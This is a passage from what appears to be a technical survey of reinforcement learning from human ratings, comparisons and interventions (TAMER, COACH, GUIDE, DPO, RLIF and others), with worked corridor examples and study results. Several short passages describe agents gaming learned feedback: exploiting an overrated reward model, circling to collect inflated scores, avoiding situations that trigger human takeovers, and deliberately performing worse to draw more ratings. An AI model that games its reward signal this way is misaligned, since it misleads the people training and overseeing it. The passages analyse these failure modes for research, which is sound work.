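where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. At $\gamma = 0$ the second term disappears and $Q$ equals $\hat H$. The function that predicts the next mark is then also the Q-function, and ordinary regression is enough to learn it. The disadvantage, as Knox and Stone pointed out in 2014, is that the trainer has to micromanage. The model can store which action is right in each state, but not what the task is for.

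People trained their later version, VI-TAMER, in the maze experiments. It keeps the model of the trainer but allows $\gamma$ above 0. While the agent acts, a second process repeatedly applies the Bellman update to every state, using the model's latest predictions. Suppose a trainer in the corridor has praised only the final step into the goal, with a +1, and the model predicts 0 elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent has no preference in A or B. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the values of C, B and A become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so this single rating is enough to make moving right the best action in every cell.

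The agent needs to know $T$ to do this. If sweeping through every state would take too long, it can search ahead from its current state instead. But the trainer can only rate moves the agent makes, so the agent may have to reach the goal before it can learn the predictions that would lead it there.

In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) got round this by having the trainer first steer the agent to the goal once. An algorithm inferred a starting reward function from this demonstration, and the trainer then corrected it with ratings. In a 30-cell maze, this significantly reduced the number of ratings needed to reach an optimal policy, and the share of negative ratings fell from 75–82% to 61–72%, depending on the discount factor. The number of ratings doesn't include the demonstration, which takes at least 19 moves.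 One of the researchers did all the training.

### Deep TAMER

A linear model works for Tetris because the designers supply useful features, such as descriptions of the board, but it can't do much with raw pixels. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and made three changes so that a few minutes of ratings would be enough to train it.

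Most of the network was trained before the person began rating actions. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, reduced two game screens of 160 by 160 pixels to 100 numbers. It was trained on screens from random play, so this stage took no human time. The person's ratings were then used to train only a small network, with two layers of 16 units, that took the 100 numbers as input.

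They also stored every mark and trained on it repeatedly. Over 100 time steps, the trainer typically gave about four marks, while the learner made ten further updates from stored marks.

The third change was in how the learner uses credit. TAMER fits the weighted sum of predictions to the mark, whereas Deep TAMER fits each action's prediction to the full mark and uses the credit to weight the error. The first update in the corridor would be the same under both rules. But if the learner trained repeatedly on that single key press, TAMER's weights would settle at −1.2 for moving left from B and −0.4 for moving right from A, while Deep TAMER would give both moves −1. Deep TAMER therefore depends more on other marks to correct its prediction for the action that did not deserve the bad mark. Warnell and colleagues chose this rule because they thought people mean their marks for individual actions,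 but they did not test the two rules separately.

Nine people each practised for 10 minutes, then spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving it around 1,000 ratings. The average agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes of training and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels. Deep reinforcement learning systems of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

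The assumed delay between an action and its rating mattered a lot. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the decisive throw or spin. A uniform delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds puts about half of the credit in that period. The bell-shaped distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested puts only about 1% there, and agents trained with it did worse. The drawback of the uniform delay is that, at 20 frames per second, it spreads each rating over about 76 actions.

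### COACH

COACH stores no score for any action. It puts the person's mark $f_t$ in place of the advantage in the policy gradient, a standard formula for changing a policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})$$

The delay parameter $d$ is the number of steps between an action and its rating. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds, in their original robot work.

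With $d = 1$, the late "bad" in the corridor applies entirely to moving left from B. Suppose the policy has one adjustable preference for each move and starts with even odds. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the preference for left falls by 0.1 and the preference for right rises by 0.1, which cuts the probability of moving left from 50% to 45%. The probability of moving right from A does not change. If the assumed delay is correct, this method assigns credit more precisely than TAMER, which spreads it out, but if the trainer is a step slower than assumed, the whole mark goes to the wrong move.

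In practice COACH softens this with a trace like the one in E-COACH, except that older actions fade by a factor $\lambda$ at every step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

With $\lambda = 0.35$, the action before the one being judged gets 35% of the mark and the one before that gets about 12%. This also lets a trainer judge a short sequence of actions with one key press.

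*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends COACH to pixel inputs. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH trains an autoencoder in advance and replays stored ratings. It stores each rating with up to ten of the actions that led to it. When it replays an action, it multiplies the update by the action's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when it was taken. If that probability has fallen from 50% to 10%, the old rating counts a fifth as much.

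That ratio corrects for changes in how often the agent takes an action, but not for why the trainer gave the rating. If the trainer praised a clumsy step because it was an improvement, the +1 can still be replayed after the agent has learned something better. Replay therefore brings back some of the problem of outdated feedback, which the original COACH avoids by using each rating once.

Deep COACH also adds a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities nearly equal. The agent always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are close, a few ratings can change its behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues reasoned that trainers who see no response become frustrated and give up.

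They tested the method in a 10 by 10 room in the video game Minecraft. The agent had to walk to a gold block or patrol the walls clockwise, and it learned each task from fewer than 100 marks in 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it kept stopping. The original COACH, with a linear policy, failed to generalise. Both trainers had co-written the paper, and there were only five runs of the first task and three of the second, so we can't tell from this experiment how many marks an ordinary user would need.

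### What old ratings are still good for

The methods differ in what they can do with a mark after the agent's behaviour has changed.

| Method | What it stores | Use of an old mark under a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | A model of the trainer's marks | Still affects predictions, until newer marks override it |
| VI-TAMER | The same model, plus values | The agent can plan new routes with it |
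| Deep TAMER | The model and every mark | The learner keeps training on it |
| COACH | Only the policy | None, beyond the change it has already made |
| Deep COACH | The policy and recent actions for each mark | The learner replays it, reweighted |

Methods that reuse past ratings more should need fewer ratings, unless people judge actions relative to the agent's recent behaviour, so that their old ratings mislead the learner.

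The published counts don't settle this, because Deep TAMER's 1,000 marks and Deep COACH's fewer than 100 come from different tasks. A Minecraft agent with three actions that moves about once a second is much easier to rate than a game at 20 frames per second. The comparison within Minecraft is more informative. Deep TAMER needed a substantial number of marks there before its behaviour changed at all, even though it also replayed them. The bonus for near-equal probabilities could explain much of the difference, since it makes Deep COACH quick to respond. Arumugam and colleagues also tuned both methods informally. A fair test would give Deep TAMER an equally responsive way to choose actions.

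### When the person stops

A model of the trainer can still predict ratings after the trainer has left. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a similar idea, a helper policy that imitates the teacher and generalises to new states, as more scalable than using human input directly. With TAMER's $\hat H$, the agent can already act without a trainer, but it stops learning. Newer methods use the predicted ratings as rewards, so the agent keeps improving.

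In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the trainer gives a continuous rating from bad to good by moving a mouse over a window instead of pressing keys. The software shifts all ratings back by a fixed 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the task, and adds them to the reward from the environment. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the ratings. After 10 minutes the trainer stops, and the network supplies the ratings for another 10.

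The discount factor is 0.99, which would normally encourage the agent to repeat loops of positively rated actions. However, in the two maze tasks each step subtracts 1 point and a rating adds at most 1, so no loop can have a positive total. Episodes also last at most 15 seconds. The first of these protections would be missing in a task without a step penalty.

Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithm trained agents to find a treasure in a maze, catch a hiding opponent, and bowl. In the two maze tasks, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same algorithm and no human guidance, and they matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. They also did better than an improved Deep TAMER with the same amount of human guidance. In bowling, all methods scored about the same. The agent in this version made one decision per roll, which suggests that much of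 the difficulty of the 2017 task came from controlling the game frame by frame.

The person was therefore present for half of the training. It is harder to say how much effort this saved, because nobody rated an agent for the full 20 minutes. As evidence that the stand-in works, Zhang and colleagues give examples of sensible predictions on behaviour it had not seen, but they do not compare training with and without it.

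*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used the ratings from the same 50 people to build a better stand-in. Ji and Chen had noticed that trainers gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments at different times. They attribute this to rising standards, although their plots could also reflect carelessness.

If a trainer's standards change, a model that predicts ratings directly can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a trainer rates wandering at 0.4 and heading for the treasure at 0.8, and later becomes stricter and rates everything 0.7 lower. Early on the agent mostly wanders, and later it mostly heads for the treasure. The model then learns ratings of about 0.4 for wandering and about 0.1 for heading for the treasure, so it rewards wandering more.

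Ji and Chen compare only ratings given within 5 seconds of each other, because the trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. Ten consecutive ratings make 45 pairs. The software marks the higher-rated behaviour as preferred, or records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, and the stand-in learns from these comparisons. However, the 45 pairs contain only ten judgements, and the method can directly compare wandering with heading for the treasure only if both occur within 5 seconds of each other.

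People rated the agents' actions for 10 minutes, or 5 for bowling, and the agents then trained without a person for another 50 minutes, or 15 for bowling. In the maze tasks, a person was present for only a sixth of the training. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation, the new stand-in did better than the original in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than the original in the treasure hunt.

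A second version fixed this by letting the 50 stand-ins vote on each pair. It performed best in every task and, in the two mazes, beat an expert-designed reward function. This is probably the strongest evidence that stand-ins are worth having. However, the votes depend on 500 minutes of human ratings per maze task, which is a lot for one agent but more reasonable if many agents will share the result.

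Fixing the stand-in also gives the learner a stable target. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classic guarantee that an extra reward won't change the best policy covers only fixed rewards of a particular form. Live ratings shift during training. Freezing them makes them fixed, but they may not have the required form, so the guarantee may still not apply.

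### Signs that training is failing

**The agent switches back and forth between two opposite actions.** The likely cause is misassigned credit. In Minecraft, Deep TAMER got stuck turning left and right because ratings for the two turns came close together and their credit windows overlapped. A narrower window helps if it still covers the trainer's actual response delay, which a short pilot can measure. Slowing the task also works. Arumugam and colleagues ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed.

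**Trainers rate similar behaviour differently at different times.** A designer can check for this, as Ji and Chen did, by comparing the ratings of nearly identical moments far apart in the session. If the ratings differ, the learner should give recent ratings more weight or compare only ratings given close together. If they differ even within a few seconds, the ratings are noisy, and adding trainers will help more than improving the model.

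When a trainer stops giving marks, it is often because the agent has succeeded. Deep COACH's trainers almost stopped giving marks once the agent patrolled correctly, and a learner that treated their silence as disapproval would have ruined a good policy. But people also get bored, so it makes sense to check the agent's performance before interpreting the silence. If the agent still needs help, showing trainers how it compares with other people's agents brings in more marks and produces better agents, according to earlier work by Li and colleagues. They also describe an experiment in which the agent deliberately behaved worse whenever trainers stopped giving marks. It got more marks, but its performance suffered.

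**Marks have no visible effect.** In Minecraft, the original COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no number of negative marks could change it. A bonus for keeping the action probabilities close together prevents this. In TAMER, a larger step size serves the same purpose but makes learning more sensitive to mistaken marks.

**The agent loses a skill it had already learned.** Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both did this on the patrol task. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few more updates, but in some runs Deep TAMER never did. Saving copies of the policy during training lets the designer go back to one that worked.

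If the predicted ratings rise after the trainer has left but the agent gets no better at the task, the agent has probably found behaviour that the model standing in for the trainer overrates. GUIDE sets aside one in five recorded episodes to test this model, but those episodes were recorded while the trainer was watching, so they leave out the agent's later behaviour. The designer should bring the trainer back to rate some of the agent's newest behaviour, then retrain the model on those ratings.

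## Learning from comparisons between two actions

A trainer who grows stricter during a session gives the same behaviour lower ratings. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because the person judges both options at the same moment and by the same standard. Suppose the agent is in cell B of the corridor and the trainer must say whether it should go left or right. A strict trainer and a lenient one would both say right. The learner has to estimate from many such answers how much better right is.

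### From answers to advantages

The usual model assumes that people tend to pick the action with the higher optimal advantage, and that they make more mistakes when the two actions are close:

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers $a$ to $b$ in state $s$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap of 0 into 50% and a large gap into nearly 100%. Economists and psychologists have long described human choices this way, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the corridor it gives these predictions:

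| Cell | Gap between right and left | Chance that one answer is "right" | Chance that ten out of ten are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.62 | 0.835 | 0.16 |
| B | 3.42 | 0.968 | 0.72 |
| C | 3.8 | 0.978 | 0.80 |

The learner estimates the advantages by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the actual answers most probable. If $k$ out of $n$ answers in a cell favour right, the best estimate of the gap is $\ln\frac{k}{n-k}$. If nine out of ten answers favour right, the estimate is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 4.3.

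If all ten answers favour the same action, the estimated gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes unanimous answers more probable. In B this happens 72% of the time. The designer therefore has to keep the estimate finite, for example with a cap or a penalty on large values. Adding half an imaginary answer to each side also works, and gives a gap of $\ln(10.5/0.5) \approx 3.0$.

When there are many states, a neural network $\hat A$ can share what it learns between them. Training minimises

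$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\hat A(s_i,a_i^+) - \hat A(s_i,a_i^-)\big),$$

where $a_i^+$ is the action the person preferred in query $i$ and $a_i^-$ is the other one. Each answer pushes the preferred action's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability that the network had given to the opposite answer. An answer that the network already predicted with 97% confidence has little effect, while a surprising one has a lot, even if the person simply pressed the wrong button.

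The agent then takes the highest-scoring action in each state, without any Bellman updates. As with TAMER, only the ranking has to be right, although the number of answers needed to rank two actions grows quickly as their values get closer. Less consistent people give answers closer to 50:50, so the learner estimates smaller gaps between the actions' values, but the ranking stays the same.

### What comparisons leave open

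Comparisons within a state determine only the differences between its actions' Q-values. If the Q-values in B were 108 and 104.58 instead of 8 and 4.58, the person would still choose right 96.8% of the time. The learner can recover $A^*$ by shifting the scores in each state so that the best action scores 0, but it cannot learn that B has a value of 8 and A a value of 6.2, however many answers it gets.

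Even if we knew the advantages exactly, many different reward functions would fit them. Imagine a second corridor where moving right and reaching the goal both give zero reward, but moving left gives −1.62 from A, −3.42 from B and −3.8 from C. It has the same optimal advantages as the original, so people would give the same answers. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes exactly how the reward can vary in reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. We can choose any number $\beta(s)$ for each state and add $\beta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\beta(s')]$ to the reward without changing the optimal policy.

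### Comparing short clips

In most studies, people compare short clips of behaviour, which may start in different states. There are two main models of how they do it. In the partial-return model, people compare the rewards collected during each clip:

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c_1} \gamma^t r_t - \sum_{c_2} \gamma^t r_t\Big)$$

The regret model replaces each reward $r_t$ with the optimal advantage $A^*(s_t,a_t)$. A clip's regret is the negated sum of its optimal advantages, which is the expected return lost through its mistakes. For one-step clips from the same state, the regret model is the same as the action-comparison model above. The partial-return model predicts that left and right are equally likely to be preferred in B, because both moves have a reward of $-1$.

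The models also disagree about longer clips. Compare a walk from A to C with a walk from C back to A. Each collects $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$, so the partial-return model is indifferent. The first walk has no regret and the second has $3.8 + 0.9 \times 3.42 \approx 6.88$, so the regret model gives the first a 99.9% chance. When moves have certain outcomes, a clip of $k$ steps has a regret of

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k V^*(\text{end})\Big).$$

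For the walk back to A, this is $10 - (-1.9 + 0.81 \times 6.2) \approx 6.88$ again. So regret, unlike partial return, depends on where a clip starts and ends.

When outcomes are uncertain, judgements based on partial return also depend on luck. Knox and colleagues consider a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and a safe option worth 0. A person who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, and even unlimited answers wouldn't show which prize was on offer. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble exactly when it is the better decision, whether it wins or loses. The researchers prove that unlimited regret-based answers always identify the optimal policies.

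This advantage depends on the demanding assumption that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour. The assumption is less plausible when people know less about the task.

### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars, and the grid also had coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

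They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual answers. Lower is better.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither model predicted them well. More direct evidence is that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which partial return cannot explain.

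The regret model also needed fewer answers to learn a good reward function. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random. Still, the study used only one small game, and people had learned its exact rewards beforehand. With a real robot, a person may have a much vaguer idea of what an optimal policy would do.

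### Teaching people to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in the same game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each clip's regret or partial return, without telling people to use it, people's answers followed that quantity more closely. Displaying these quantities isn't practical in most applications, because calculating either one requires the reward function that the system is meant to learn.

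In a more practical experiment, people learned to work out either regret or partial return themselves, with ten people in each group. This also brought their answers closer to the chosen model. Answers from people trained on regret led to good reward functions more often than answers from untrained people. Training on partial return did not have this benefit.

However, regret training did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, while partial-return training did. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game was too tiring, and people trained on regret did report more trouble focusing. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not in others. Regret therefore seems closer to what people do naturally, but harder to teach as an explicit calculation.

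### When an advantage passes for a reward

Most software for learning from clips uses the partial return model and treats the score it fits to each step as a reward. The regret model has the same formula except for the quantity it adds up, so if people actually answer by regret, the fitted score is an optimal advantage.

Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that this doesn't change the optimal policy if the fitted advantages are exact. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all others score less, so the best possible return from any state is 0. The value of an action is therefore its immediate score, at any discount factor. Such scores also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait for distant consequences. In a test on 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated answers than from the true rewards.

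Errors in the fit can change this. If the scores are too high, the agent may circle forever to collect them, as it did in the corridor when every advantage was 3 too high. If they are too low, it may end the task early, even through a bad action. Suppose moving left from A dropped the agent into a pit, which gave a reward of $-1$ and ended the task. The optimal advantage of that move would be $-1 - 6.2 = -7.2$. If every fitted advantage is 5 too low, walking to the goal scores $-5 - 4.5 - 4.05 = -13.55$ and jumping into the pit scores $-12.2$, so the agent jumps. An agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step would still walk to the goal.

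The researchers predicted the direction of the error from the total score of the highest-scoring loop in the environment. If the total was positive, the agent would avoid ending the task, and if it was negative, the agent would try to end it. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds, again with simulated answers. Treating advantages as rewards affected performance in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction.

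One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. This removed the difference between the two ways of using the advantages, but the researchers advise against it, because if people had actually judged by partial return, the subtraction would corrupt a genuine reward function. They prefer to let clips continue past the end of the task, with a score of 0 for each extra step. For example, one clip might enter the goal from C and then rest there, while another goes from B through C to the goal. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret has no preference. If the learner had added a constant to every real move, it would count once in the first clip and nearly twice in the second, so fitting the person's answers pushes the constant towards 0. In the experiments, extending the clips brought the highest scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

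The same reasoning may explain a common practice with language models. Developers often fit a score to single responses and then train the model to maximise each response's score on its own, as if $\gamma$ were 0. Treating $\gamma$ as 0 is hard to justify if the score is a reward in a long conversation, but it is correct if the score is an optimal advantage.

### Fitting the policy directly

Contrastive preference learning avoids the question of what to do with the score by never fitting one. Using the equivalence given earlier, Hejna and colleagues replace the advantage in the regret model with $\alpha \log \pi(a|s)$, so the loss for one answer contains only the policy's own probabilities:

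$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)\Big)$$

For a single choice in B with $\alpha = 1$, the predicted probability that the person prefers right equals the policy's probability of going right. If nine of ten answers favor right, the fitted policy therefore goes right 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy's odds of going right are squared, from 9:1 to 81:1.

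Because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, the learner can't add a constant to the scores. Hejna and colleagues prove that the fitted scores are always the exact optimal advantages of some reward function, however few answers there are, but it may be the wrong reward function. Suppose the agent could also wait in B and nobody had been asked about waiting. A policy that goes right with probability 0.09, left with probability 0.01 and waits with probability 0.9 fits the answers as well as one that goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, because the fit depends only on the ratio of right to left.

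To prevent this, the method multiplies the rejected clip's log-probabilities by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the answer "right" has a probability of 0.47 under the policy that mostly waits and 0.74 under the other, so the learner now favours actions that appear in the data.

The method mainly saves computation. With camera images, its networks had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL, which fits a reward function first. However, the method assumes that people judge by regret and that the designer knows their discount factor. It also needs a lot of memory for long clips.

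If clips are one step long and start in the same state, a version of the method that keeps the policy close to a reference policy becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training language models on comparisons. DPO therefore learns from comparisons between actions, where each action is a whole response.

### Fitting a Q-function through the rewards it implies

Inverse preference learning keeps the Q-function and drops the reward function. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, rearrange the Bellman equation to calculate the reward that a Q-function implies:

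$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

In B, this gives $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$ for right and $4.58 - 0.9 \times 6.2 = -1$ for left, which are the correct rewards. The learner adjusts $Q$ until the implied rewards predict people's answers. It alternates this with updates to $V$, so that $V$ reflects the best policy found so far.

The method assumes that people judge by partial return. If they prefer right in B because of where it leads, the learner counts the future twice. The method also has to limit the constant that can be added to every reward without affecting the fit to people's answers. At $\gamma = 0.9$, in a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every Q-value and fits the answers equally well. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise the squares of the implied rewards. Without this penalty, the score on one simulated walking task fell from 60 to 5.

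The saving is smaller than with contrastive preference learning. The networks had about 20% fewer parameters than those used with an ordinary learned reward, and less than a tenth as many as those in Preference Transformer, a more elaborate way of learning rewards. The method also has no separate reward function to tune. It still needs many answers. On a simulated button-pressing task, the success rate rose from 53% with 500 scripted answers to 90% with 4,000.

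Both papers used the same real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 answers for the "expert" datasets and 500 for the "replay" ones. The last column shows each paper's results for the same method, which learns a reward first.

| Dataset | Contrastive preference learning | Inverse preference learning | Reward learned first (contrastive paper / inverse paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
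| Walker, expert | 109.2 | 108.5 | 99.9 / 109.1 |
| Walker, replay | 48.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 / 68.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.1 | 74.5 | 88.6 / 103.0 |
| Hopper, replay | 72.4 | 73.6 | 60.2 / 70.2 |

Neither direct method is consistently better than learning a reward first, and the scores for that baseline differ by up to 14 points between the papers, so small differences mean little. Contrastive preference learning also had extra labels here, because Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. They suspect that the method did badly on the walker replay data because one person had labelled the clips by fixed rules, which may not follow regret. These results show that the direct methods save computation, but not that they need fewer human answers.

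### Whose continuation counts

The regret model above assumes that optimal behaviour follows each action. Cho and colleagues object that this treats every clip as if an optimal agent had produced it. They define regret with the Q-function of the policy $\pi$ that produced the clip, so the score of an action is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$. For the agent that always moves left, both moves from B have a $Q^\pi$ of −10, so this model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers right, whereas the original model predicts 96.8%. Within a state, it ranks actions in the same order as the advantage $A^\pi$, which COACH assumes people are rating.

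For a policy that is also rewarded for randomness, the new score equals

$$\alpha\big(\log \pi^*(a|s) - D\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the clip's policy will depart from the optimal one in later steps. Cho and colleagues estimate $D$ from the rest of the clip, so the designer has to record which policy produced it. If nobody knows, the learner can pretend that the policy always takes the actions seen in the clip. This worked nearly as well when all the clips came from one policy, but clearly worse when they came from several.

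Cho and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated robot tasks with four datasets each. Their method had a higher success rate than contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 cases and than P-IQL in 14. More surprisingly, contrastive preference learning did worse than P-IQL in 23 cases, although it had beaten P-IQL on most of these tasks in the original paper. Cho and colleagues generated their simulated answers by a simpler procedure, which they say may have made the answers noisier. If that explains the reversal, contrastive preference learning may also do poorly with real people, whose answers are noisy too.

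*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to text. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a model with 4 billion parameters won 60.1% of comparisons after training with the new method and 44.5% after training with DPO. The new method also seemed to need less data on school mathematics. Adding 30,000 pairs that marked unfinished solutions as worse than complete ones raised DPO's score by about 3 to 5 percentage points but hardly changed the new method's.

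But KTO, which learns from separate good-or-bad labels and doesn't use regret, had a 63.9% win rate on Arena-Hard. The gain over DPO is therefore weak evidence that regret is the right model of human judgement. The training preferences were synthetic or came from checking whether answers were correct, and Cho and colleagues had used simulated answers too. Neither paper tested whether people comparing two actions imagine the best continuation or the one the agent is likely to produce.

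## Learning from interventions and corrections

In a comparison, the person picks from options the software chose, while in an intervention they also decide when to give feedback. In the corridor example, a person who stops the agent in B and sends it right indicates that left is unacceptable and right is better. If the agent had just walked there from A, a designer might also conclude that the move from A was good enough, because the person didn't stop it. This evidence requires no extra key presses, and a half-competent agent produces a lot of it.

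All three conclusions are assumptions about people, and recent data from real supervisors weaken the case for each. The first learning methods mostly assumed they were true.

### Constraints, penalties and thresholds

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turned the conclusions into constraints on a score $Q(s,a)$. In the fuller account, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the score is a cost. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the constraints are:

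- $Q(s,a) \geq B$ for every action the person let pass;
- $Q(s,a) < B$ for the agent's last actions before the takeover;
- $Q(s,a_h) > Q(s,a')$ for every action $a_h$ the person took and every alternative $a'$.

The threshold $B$ can be any number, and Spencer and colleagues used 0. The designer decides how many of the actions before a takeover count as bad. Training penalises each broken constraint by the amount of the violation. The scores don't have to satisfy the Bellman equation, so they separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones without measuring long-run value. That distinction is much easier to learn than long-run value. A car learned from scratch to avoid collisions with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

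But an agent that makes only acceptable moves may still not finish the task. Suppose the person tolerates any single move that loses less than 2 in expected return. Moving left from B or C loses more than that, but moving left from A loses only 1.62. An agent that bumps into the left wall forever would therefore satisfy every constraint.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives rewards from the moments when a person takes over from the policy. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. Bellman updates then spread the penalty to earlier steps that made a takeover likely. The person's actions don't have to be good. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, copying the driver would teach the car to brake late, while the penalty teaches it to stay out of such situations.

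Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated supervisor that usually stepped in when the Q-value of the agent's action was at least $\delta$ below that of its own. On a simulated hopping robot, the supervisor's own policy scored only about 15% of the reference level, but the agent trained with RLIF scored 108%. HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's actions during takeovers, reached 25%. The timing of takeovers had a large effect. With a weak supervisor on a walking robot, RLIF scored 103% when takeovers followed the value gap and 19% when they came at random. A real robot arm supervised by a human operator learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes.

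RLIF has the same weakness as the constraints, because an agent that bumps into the wall in A never receives a −1. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, produced this failure in a moon-landing game. Their supervisor stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their method, RIFT, addresses this by adding a penalty for departing from the policy the agent started with.

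In the corridor at $\gamma = 0.9$, we calculate that an agent that avoids takeovers but otherwise acts as randomly as possible, as RLIF's underlying algorithm encourages, goes left from A about 84% of the time. RIFT reduces this to 21% if the starting policy goes right 80% of the time in every cell. The remedy therefore depends on a starting policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task.

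Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the fixed threshold with a probability:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\;\Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the person's own policy, $\hat\pi$ is what the person expects the agent to do, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps a gap of 0 to a probability of 50%. The formula uses the person's expectation because people usually have to decide before they see the agent's action. For example, with $c = 2$, a person in B who would go right themselves takes over with probability 0.92 if they expect the agent to go left. The probability is 0.39 if they think either move is equally likely, and 0.05 if they trust the agent to go right nine times out of ten. A person can therefore leave the agent in control because they trust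 it, as well as because they approve of what it did.

MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations, to predict when the person takes over and what they do. Starting from a policy trained on 120 demonstrations, it reached 80% success at pushing a block through a matching hole with a real robot arm after four rounds of three runs each. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, the formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. However, the formula uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

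### Proxy Value Propagation

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces PVP, a method that assigns values to the actions in a human takeover and uses Bellman updates to propagate those values to other states.

1. The agent acts while a person watches. The software stores every step that the person lets pass.
2. The person holds down a button to take control. The software carries out and stores the person's action $a_h$. It also stores the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken.
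3. The learner fits $Q(s,a_h)$ to +1 and $Q(s,a_n)$ to −1.
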